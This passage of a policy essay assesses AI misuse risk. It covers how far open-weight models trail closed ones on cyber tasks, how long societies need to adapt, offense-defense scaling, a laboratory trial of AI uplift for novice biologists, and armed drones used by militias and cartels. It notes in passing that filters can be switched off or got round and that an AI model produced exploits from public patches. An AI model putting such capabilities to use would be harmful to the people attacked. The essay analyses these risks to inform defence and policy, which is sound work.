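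In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on cyber skills only. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about other fields.

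The newest figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis that covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The table also includes two results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and an earlier estimate from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Published | Source | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 |
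| December 2025 | AISI | General, using outside data | 4–8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 (6–10 for open models released January–September 2025) |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6–7 |

I wouldn't read a trend into these numbers, because the tests differ so much. Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one cyber benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag on that benchmark was under five months.

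The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and suggests that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, poor hosting of the open models may exaggerate the gap on the private ones.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in ability when the frontier moves in jumps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test with a similar result for a later Chinese model. AISI measured some of the largest jumps it has seen in April 2026,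 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says the lag it measured can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce them.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would have the same ability between April and July 2027, counting from the report, or sooner, counting from the models' release.

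Some attackers won't have to wait for open models to catch up, because a spy agency might steal a closed model's weights and a patient user might get round its filters. Attackers who lack the expensive computers needed to run the largest open models will have to wait longer, until smaller models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

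### Adaptation time

Adaptation time is how long a society needs to build and deploy defences after a dangerous capability first appears. Nobody has a good general measurement of it, so the following example is invented. Suppose a capability reaches open-weight models after six months, and defences take 18 months. Attackers then have the capability for 12 months before the defences are ready:

**exposure = adaptation time − lag**

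If the result is zero or negative, there is no exposure. If attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.1 a year, as in the earlier invented example, 12 months of exposure would mean about a 10 per cent chance of at least one successful attack.

| Change to the example | Lag | Adaptation time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| The developer delays release by two weeks | 6.5 | 18 | 11.5 |
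| Restrictions double the lag | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Better tools halve the adaptation time | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Both of the last two changes | 12 | 9 | None |
| Defenders start six months late | 6 | 24 | 18 |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks is useful for fixing particular flaws, but makes little difference to defences that take a year and a half.

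The subtraction treats each capability separately, but new ones keep appearing. If one appeared every six months and each left a society exposed for 12 months, the society would on average be exposed to two at any time. It would do better to invest in defences that help against all of them, such as faster software updates, than to start again with each new threat.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shows how quickly a capable defender can adapt. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

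Fixing a software flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, a delay that security researchers call a patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap using only information that was public at the time. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each within two days. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed. Both browsers now ship updates every week, so an attacker that fast could still have several days to strike. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

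Most software has fewer people maintaining it than Firefox. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of web applications. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due, and that governments told affected organisations to take their systems offline in the meantime. Sundararajan's *Black October* adds that volunteers did much of the repair work and that the first patch didn't cover older versions of PHP. Writing the patch took far less time than installing it on every machine that needed it.

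Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice after the Zero Energy result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes its deputy technology chief telling organisations to address flaws within hours and disconnect old systems they can't maintain. He acknowledged that this advice wasn't new but said it had become more urgent. The delay comes mostly from old equipment and a lack of money and staff, and a new invention wouldn't necessarily shorten it.

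### What happens when both sides get better tools

Deploying defences faster helps only if they work against attackers who also have AI. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more, whereas most earlier work examined whether a technology favours one or the other. This approach suits AI because AI gives each side more skilled labour for the same money.

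In one of their models, attackers and defenders both search a program for flaws. Defenders repair the ones they find, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. In a simplified version, a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The chance that the attacker has found a particular flaw and the defender hasn't is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

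| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 99% | 9% |

As attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because it starts to find flaws that nobody has repaired, but the defender benefits once both sides search well, because few flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where small armies leave gaps that an invader can exploit, but large enough armies can defend the whole front.

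The turning point may be a long way off, though. If there were 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attacker would almost certainly get in even if both sides found 99 per cent of them. Each side would have to find about 99.99 per cent before the attacker's chance fell back to 9 per cent. Mozilla's 423 fixes in a month help Firefox users, but they also suggest that large programs have contained far more than ten flaws. Programmers also keep introducing flaws as they add new code.

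My simplified version also assumes that the attacker and defender search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the defender will miss fewer of the flaws the attacker finds. But it then matters more who finds each flaw first and how quickly the repair reaches users. Early access can therefore help defenders a lot, but the patch gap can cancel some of that benefit.

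Whether AI favours defenders differs by field. The software result depends on defenders eventually fixing every flaw and copying each fix with almost no effort. But nobody can remove every weakness from the human immune system, and vaccination takes organising, as Amodei noted. Attackers also face physical obstacles in biology that they don't face in software, so extra intelligence may help them less than it would help a hacker. Evidence that AI favours defenders in one field is therefore weak evidence about another.

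### Restrict access, prepare, or spread the defences

The case for restricting access is strongest where defence is slow or ineffective. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare dangerous AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and propose that states keep it away from terrorists and small pariah states in three ways:

- **Compute security.** Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, much as they control uranium.
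- **Information security.** Developers would protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft.
- **AI security.** Companies would build in measures that detect and block malicious use, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

Rival states have reason to cooperate on restriction, since none of them wants terrorists to have a plague. Restriction also doesn't depend on millions of organisations improving their defences in time. In the invented example, doubling the lag removes half the exposure even if no hospital improves its defences.

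The comparison with uranium is limited because a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium, while developers keep finding ways to get the same AI performance from less hardware. Protecting model weights from theft doesn't help if a company releases them publicly, and the leading open-weight models in AISI's tests came from China, where American law has limited reach. I think chip controls could still lengthen the lag, but they would have to work before a dangerous model is released, because they can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

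In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the first developer to reach a capability needs enormous resources, but the cost then falls quickly. Permanent control, she argues, would therefore mean policing more and more people. She calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to make society more resilient. AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

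This seems the most realistic account of how a lag helps, but the buffer may not be long enough. Someone has to notice the capability early, tell the people who can defend against it, and pay them to act. Mozilla could do a year's work in a month because it had Mythos Preview, the source code and a security team. A health ministry with six months' warning of a new biological capability might do little more in that time than sign contracts.

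Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, puts more emphasis on giving defenders the tools. In his July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that hospitals and city halls are insecure partly because they can't afford staff to install patches and monitor their networks. AI agents could do that work around the clock at a price these institutions could afford. He expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but admits that attackers may adopt it earlier.

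Barak also worries that restricting advanced AI to a chosen few would concentrate power. He would still restrict help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but mainly to buy time for other defences, such as early detection of viruses and faster vaccines. So he and Toner disagree less than their different emphases suggest. He argues more generally that well-intentioned people can shift many contests in favour of defence if intelligence grows with computing power and they have far more computing power than attackers. They would have to use that computing power for defence, which hospitals cannot currently do.

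The same problem is central to the dispute over open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has far more people who know how to use these models than a typical hospital does.

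### Slow adoption and who benefits from it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that society will have to adapt so quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is slowest, because organisations have to change how they work and because law and caution limit the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took nearly forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, since they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

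They prefer resilience over non-proliferation. A model asked to write an email often lacks the context to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers, where more of that context is available. They also think that restricting AI to a few companies would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would rather have many overlapping protections, so that no single breach is ruinous.

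The adoption data from 2025 fit their account reasonably well if one distinguishes trying AI from relying on it. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that about 55 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2025. It has spread much faster than personal computers had at a similar stage. But workers used it for only 5.7 per cent of their working hours, up from 4.1 per cent nine months earlier. These figures can't confirm that the full change will take decades, and a small share of hours may still include important work.

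The PHP repairs are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but Mozilla's experience in 2026 is harder to reconcile with slow change. An organisation with the right staff can get a year's worth of results from a new model within weeks, even while the average organisation does very little with it.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change, they later agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger form of general AI, and that such a system, if deployed soon, would not be normal. Their forecast of slow adoption therefore applies to AI of roughly the present kind, and is less reassuring about scenarios that start with a far more capable system.

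National AI adoption figures are averages over law-abiding organisations, so they are almost no guide to how quickly a few dozen attackers will start using a new model. Safety tests, liability, procurement rules and staff training slow adoption in a hospital but barely affect a criminal. A hospital also needs its AI to be right almost every time, whereas an attacker can fail repeatedly and lose only some computing time.

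Attackers also face obstacles. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had visibly changed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this after October's run of serious flaws, but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious website.

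The October events don't settle the matter. Defenders found the PHP flaws, so their discovery isn't evidence that criminals had adopted AI. Still, Sundararajan reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet security company, claimed attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards. Whether or not AI wrote those attacks, attackers responded within hours, before some people running old versions of PHP had a patch to install.

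Slow adoption also counts against resilience, the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor propose, because organisations have to adopt that too. A hospital that takes five years to introduce AI into its record-keeping probably won't get AI network monitoring running in six months. Their policy will work fastest where one organisation can protect many others. Mozilla can send a fix to some 200 million Firefox users without any of them having to learn anything, while replacing old hospital equipment takes a separate budget and decision in every hospital.

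## Pathogens and armed drones in the hands of small groups

Writers who worry about small groups with AI often mention engineered pathogens, partly because no health ministry can protect 200 million people as quickly as a software update can protect computers. They mention cheap armed drones almost as often. The two weapons would threaten a state in different ways. A pathogen could kill a large share of the population and still leave the police and army in charge of the survivors. Drones kill far fewer people, but they let a small armed group attack the police and army directly.

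### From intent to outbreak

A deliberate epidemic has to get through seven stages, and AI would probably help much more with some than with others.

| Stage | What has to happen | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to kill large numbers of strangers | Little, unless persuasive AI makes recruitment easier |
| Knowledge | The attackers learn what to do | A great deal, since AI can explain and plan |
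| Materials | They obtain supplies without raising suspicion | Something, though sellers can still refuse an order |
| Laboratory skill | They carry out delicate work correctly | Something, through advice when the work goes wrong |
| Release | They expose people before anyone stops them | Something, through planning |
| Spread | The disease passes from person to person | Little, unless AI helps experts design a new pathogen |
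| Response | Doctors and officials fail to contain it | AI could help the defenders, with earlier detection and faster vaccines |

Nobody has measured most of these effects. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak attributes the rarity of biological, chemical and nuclear attacks partly to the need to get materials, make the weapon and distribute it undetected. He thinks biological weapons depend more on information than the others do, since many people could already get the materials. The history of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that information isn't enough. The cult had money, trained scientists and several years, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

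AI was already strong at the knowledge stage in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model could match a team of top virologists by April of that year on a written test about experiments that had gone wrong. Most of the specialists the institute surveyed had not expected this until after 2030. But a written test can't show whether a beginner with the same model could do the lab work.

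### Testing novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on that comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested for uplift, which is how much using AI improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other available tools. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

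Participants in both groups worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks imitated the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far.

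With so few successes to compare, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The same model gave an estimate of about 1.3 for the three core tasks together, so the effect doesn't compound from task to task.

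The headline result is less reassuring than it looks, because the trial provides good evidence against a dramatic effect from AI but little against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time, rising to 73 per cent if AI had tripled the odds.

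The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers on one core task, and beginners had trouble spotting the errors. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

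The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a laboratory and all the supplies, didn't need to hide, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might learn to use AI better. The models have also improved a great deal since the trial, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to be public.

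The evidence on newer models is mainly their developers' own assessments. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons and help with novel ones. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic is judging its own product, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its product's dangers. The assessment also concerns different people from those Hong and colleagues studied. A model might save a trained team months of work even if it does little for a beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

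The misuse that Anthropic has reported fits that pattern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose work could support biological weapons. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor* adds that there were five such cases, and that Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the authorities. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, stresses that all five users tried to hide who they were. He also quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who saw nothing in the cases that required AI, but thought AI put such work within reach of more people. Kevin Esvelt of MIT was very worried, but said the cases were not evidence of an imminent attack.

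The cases don't fully fit Amodei's picture of AI turning an angry amateur into a virologist, because these users were already scientists. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether any of them meant harm. AI also hasn't removed the need for people. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence, as of October 2026, that an AI agent had itself started or carried out a biological weapons project.

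### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists on the written test by early 2026.

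AI had already matched them, so on a literal reading the experts should have put the risk at five times their baseline. But participants in Hong's trial had access to o3, among other models, and were no more likely to finish the core tasks. The experts probably assumed that a model that could pass the test would help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did.

Parry, Williams and colleagues checked this assumption in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

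| | Complete the core tasks with AI | Complete them with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters' median | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters' median | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists did worst, though there were only 17 of them, so the comparison is noisy. After learning the result, the forecasters who took part a second time lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. So they thought a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success rate would only about double the risk from their original estimate, which makes sense if the other stages stop most attempts.

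*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, estimates the risk stage by stage. It assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Another version, GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, has it rising from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which shows how much such figures depend on judgement. The confidence interval for the core tasks in Hong's trial extends to a 2.6-fold increase, from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, so the trial doesn't quite rule out a gain of 10 points. But its tasks were much simpler than making a pathogen as complex as influenza.

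Safeguards greatly lower these forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed that AI companies prevented users from bypassing their filters, that the most capable models stayed closed, and that sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The protection from closed models may not last, because open-weight models trail them by months. Screening doesn't depend on closed models, since a seller can refuse an order whichever model the buyer used. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US Congress for stricter legal control of synthetic DNA orders.

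Governments are also spending on the response stage. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in the autumn of 2026, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of exercises about an AI-assisted biological threat and proposes, among other measures, better disease surveillance and early warning. Both would also help against natural outbreaks, so they would be worth having even if the sceptics are right about AI.

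### Mass death and the loss of government

All these forecasts are about an event much smaller than COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 150 times the 100,000 in the forecasting question. In GovAI's second version, a 0.85-percentage-point increase in risk adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average epidemic of around 1.4 million deaths, less than a tenth of COVID-19's toll in those two years, though that average may include a small chance of something far worse. Even if all these numbers are right, it does not follow that any state would fail.

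Past epidemics show how loosely the number of deaths and the loss of government go together.

| Epidemic | Share of population killed | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in England, 1348–49 | Between a third and a half | Courts and parliament paused, then the crown carried on |
| Ebola in Liberia, 2014–15 | About 0.1% | Health care broke down, and order held with foreign help |
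| COVID-19 in Peru, 2020–22 | About 0.6% | Three presidents in just over a week, but no loss of state capacity on a national scale |

The Black Death may have killed enough people to pass Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. In England, King Edward III postponed a parliament and the royal courts closed for a time. But in June 1349, while people were still dying, the government ordered wages kept at their old level. A statute of 1351 tightened the rule, and local justices fined large numbers of workers for breaking it. The crown kept taxing and went back to fighting France. The great revolt did not come until 1381, after a poll tax, and the crown survived that too.

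This is an example of mass death without state failure, but it is only partly reassuring. Most people in fourteenth-century England lived close to the land that fed them, and their government provided very few services. No modern state has faced anything like that death rate. It would kill at least a third of the people who run a modern country's power stations, water supply and food deliveries, and fear would keep many of the others at home.

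Liberia came much closer to failure with far fewer deaths. Ebola killed about 4,800 of its more than four million people. The country was still recovering from a civil war that had ended in 2003. It already had few doctors, and the outbreak killed some of them. Hospitals closed, and patients with other illnesses had nowhere to go. In August 2014, soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a poor district of the capital, and soldiers fired on protesters. A 15-year-old boy died. The next month, the defence minister told the United Nations Security Council that the disease threatened Liberia's existence as a nation.

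The government lifted the quarantine after ten days, and community leaders helped trace the sick. United Nations peacekeepers were already in the country, and the United States sent troops to build treatment centres. By May 2015 the outbreak was over, apart from a few later cases, and in January 2018 one elected president handed power to another. By the definition of state failure used here, Liberia lost much of one basic service for some months, but its government did not collapse. Outside help mattered a lot, and a pandemic that hit every country at once might have left no country free to send it.

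Peru had one of the highest recorded death rates from COVID-19. Congress removed its president in November 2020 over corruption allegations, his successor resigned within days after protests, and a third man took over. Despite this political turmoil at the top, the tax office and the police kept working, and the country held elections the following spring. The pandemic temporarily led many states to do more. As Barak mentions, governments ordered people to stay at home, and for a time most did.

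These cases suggest that a pathogen would have to do more than kill people to break a state. It could stop enough police, soldiers and essential workers from turning up, or split the elite over who should command them, as happened in Mogadishu and Moscow for other reasons. A deliberate attacker could also strike again, and people who put up with hardship in a natural epidemic because they expect it to end might not put up with it if they expected more attacks. That is the strongest reason to think an engineered epidemic would be more dangerous politically than a natural one of the same size.

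Extinction would be far harder to cause. A 2025 analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that AI could possibly cause it, but that this would be extremely difficult to bring about. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he was more concerned about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI doom. Among the routes to extinction that the analysis considered, a pandemic was a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's people would leave about 800,000 alive.

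RAND's conclusion is no reason to worry less about state failure, because a disease that left 800,000 survivors worldwide would have destroyed every government long before it killed that many people. Topping a list of extinction risks also doesn't make a pathogen the most likely cause of state failure.

### Armed drones and the monopoly of force

An armed group that bombs a police station with a drone directly attacks the monopoly of force in Weber's definition of the state. Such attacks also weaken the military advantage that, according to Goldstone and colleagues, keeps most governments in power. Drones are eroding that advantage in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, according to Finabel (2026), a European military research body. A militia can now order a drone online, whereas aircraft used to require runways, trained pilots and a defence budget.

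Most of these drones still need a person to fly them, usually over a radio link that a defender can jam or trace. Autonomous weapons would find and attack targets without a pilot, so a few dozen people could launch hundreds of drones at once, and jamming would no longer stop them. The attackers might also stay anonymous, because weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, giving investigators little evidence (Small Wars Journal, August 2026). A government that can't tell who attacked it will find it hard to punish or negotiate with them.

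Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario called "21st Century Visigoths", in which persuasive AI helps terrorists recruit technical experts and cheap autonomous weapons give even small groups serious power. States militarise in response, civil wars break out, and rebuilding gets harder as the weapons spread. Martin rates this and similar scenarios of decay as very plausible but mostly not severe enough to end civilisation, with the spread of weapons as the main exception. He says these ratings are intuitions. He also expected autonomous drones to become important later than biological weapons or cyberattacks.

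Armed groups have adopted ordinary drones faster than that. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, which records political violence, counts 469 non-state groups that attacked with drones in the previous five years. Fifty-eight of them first did so in 2025. Regional figures come from Amaya's CNN report *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (September 2026); The Guardian; NCITE (2026), an American terrorism research centre whose count Small Wars Journal summarises; and ADF Magazine, which covers African armed forces.

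| Region | Period | Recorded drone attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 2018 to August 2026 | About 670, more than 72% of them since January 2025 |
| Colombia | 2025 | 149 by ACLED's count, 333 by the defence ministry's |
| Mexico | 2021–2025 | 221 by cartels and other criminal groups |
| Africa | 2025 | Nearly 60 by insurgents, almost triple the year before |

The groups use drones for different purposes. In Colombia, most attacks have hit police, army patrols and rival groups. Newser's *Drug Gangs Here Turn Cheap Drones Into Killing Machines* (2026) cites the military's count of roughly 400 attacks since April 2024, which killed nearly 60 soldiers and police officers. One strike before Christmas killed seven soldiers as they slept at a base. Mexican cartels target civilians and private property more often than most armed groups do. According to Small Wars Journal, researcher Håvard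 Haugstvedt interprets the cartels' strikes on farming villages as messages meant to weaken support for a rival cartel. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, uses drones to bomb army posts and to scout for ground assaults on them. Lawfare lists Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo among JNIM's targets.

Small commercial drones can't carry much, and the death toll per attack is low by the standards of war. The Colombian military's figures imply about one death for every seven attacks, and *Colombia Drone Warfare*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, cites only 17 confirmed deaths up to October 2025. In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, Dass (2026) thinks that drones used by individuals and small cells would mainly cause fear, and fear has political effects. If police stop patrolling a valley because of drones, the state has lost some control of it even if no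 one has died.

### How much of this involves AI

Very little of the documented use seems to involve AI. The counts above cover armed drones of every kind, and reporters mostly describe commercial models with explosives attached, flown by a person. The experts who spoke to Amaya knew of no criminal group in Latin America that had used kamikaze drones, which crash into their targets. JNIM carries out one-way attacks in Africa, but a pilot can steer those too. Guerrillas in Colombia have sent several drones at once in attacks that people call swarms, but the drones don't necessarily coordinate themselves.

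Broekaert and Clarke describe jihadist groups using AI for propaganda, for radicalising individuals through chatbots, and for planning operations, but treat its use in weapons as a possibility. The drone record is therefore evidence that small groups quickly adopt a cheap weapon when they can buy it, but it doesn't show what they would do with autonomous weapons.

Small groups may soon have AI-guided explosive drones. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use them, and InSight Crime, a website that investigates organised crime, expects criminals in Latin America to copy them. Former soldiers can spread the skills, and Mexican groups have already hired Colombian veterans to help them attach explosives to drones. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes terrorist drone use as long stable periods interrupted by bursts of rapid innovation, so a year or two without much change would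 be weak evidence that the next year will be the same.

### Defences, and what a drone cannot do

Mexico's defence minister says that 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border are getting good results. In September 2026 American forces there used a laser to shoot down three drones that allegedly belonged to cartels. Ecuadorian police stopped a drone carrying explosives to a prison in March, according to Diálogo Américas' *Drones*, and Nigerian soldiers shot down another as it approached a brigade headquarters. Each of these defences protected a border or a known target, and a government can't put a jammer in every village. *Illicit Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Latin America's criminal drones are less advanced than those used in wars but may be harder to defend against, because organised crime is so dispersed.

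Reliable success rates for drone attacks are hard to find. Grey Dynamics cites Colombian press reports of 8,395 attempted drone attacks between 2024 and 2026, against 418 verified strikes. The two figures come from different sources and would imply a failure rate of about 95 per cent only if they measured the same thing. The gap could reflect interceptions, crashes, harmless misses or different ways of counting.

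Even if defences really did stop 95 per cent of drones, a large attack would still be likely to succeed. If each drone independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attack with five drones would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one hit, and an attack with 100 drones more than 99 per cent. Today the number of skilled pilots limits the size of an attack. Autonomy would remove that limit, and defenders would then need weapons as cheap and plentiful as the drones.

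Governments can get drones too, usually better ones. Colombia has arranged to borrow three Reaper drones from the United States. Myanmar's rebels had an early advantage with small drones, until the army acquired large numbers of its own. In Haiti, security forces' drone strikes killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children, according to Human Rights Watch figures that Amaya cites. The gangs still kept control of most of the capital, and the government didn't have enough police to hold the streets after the strikes.

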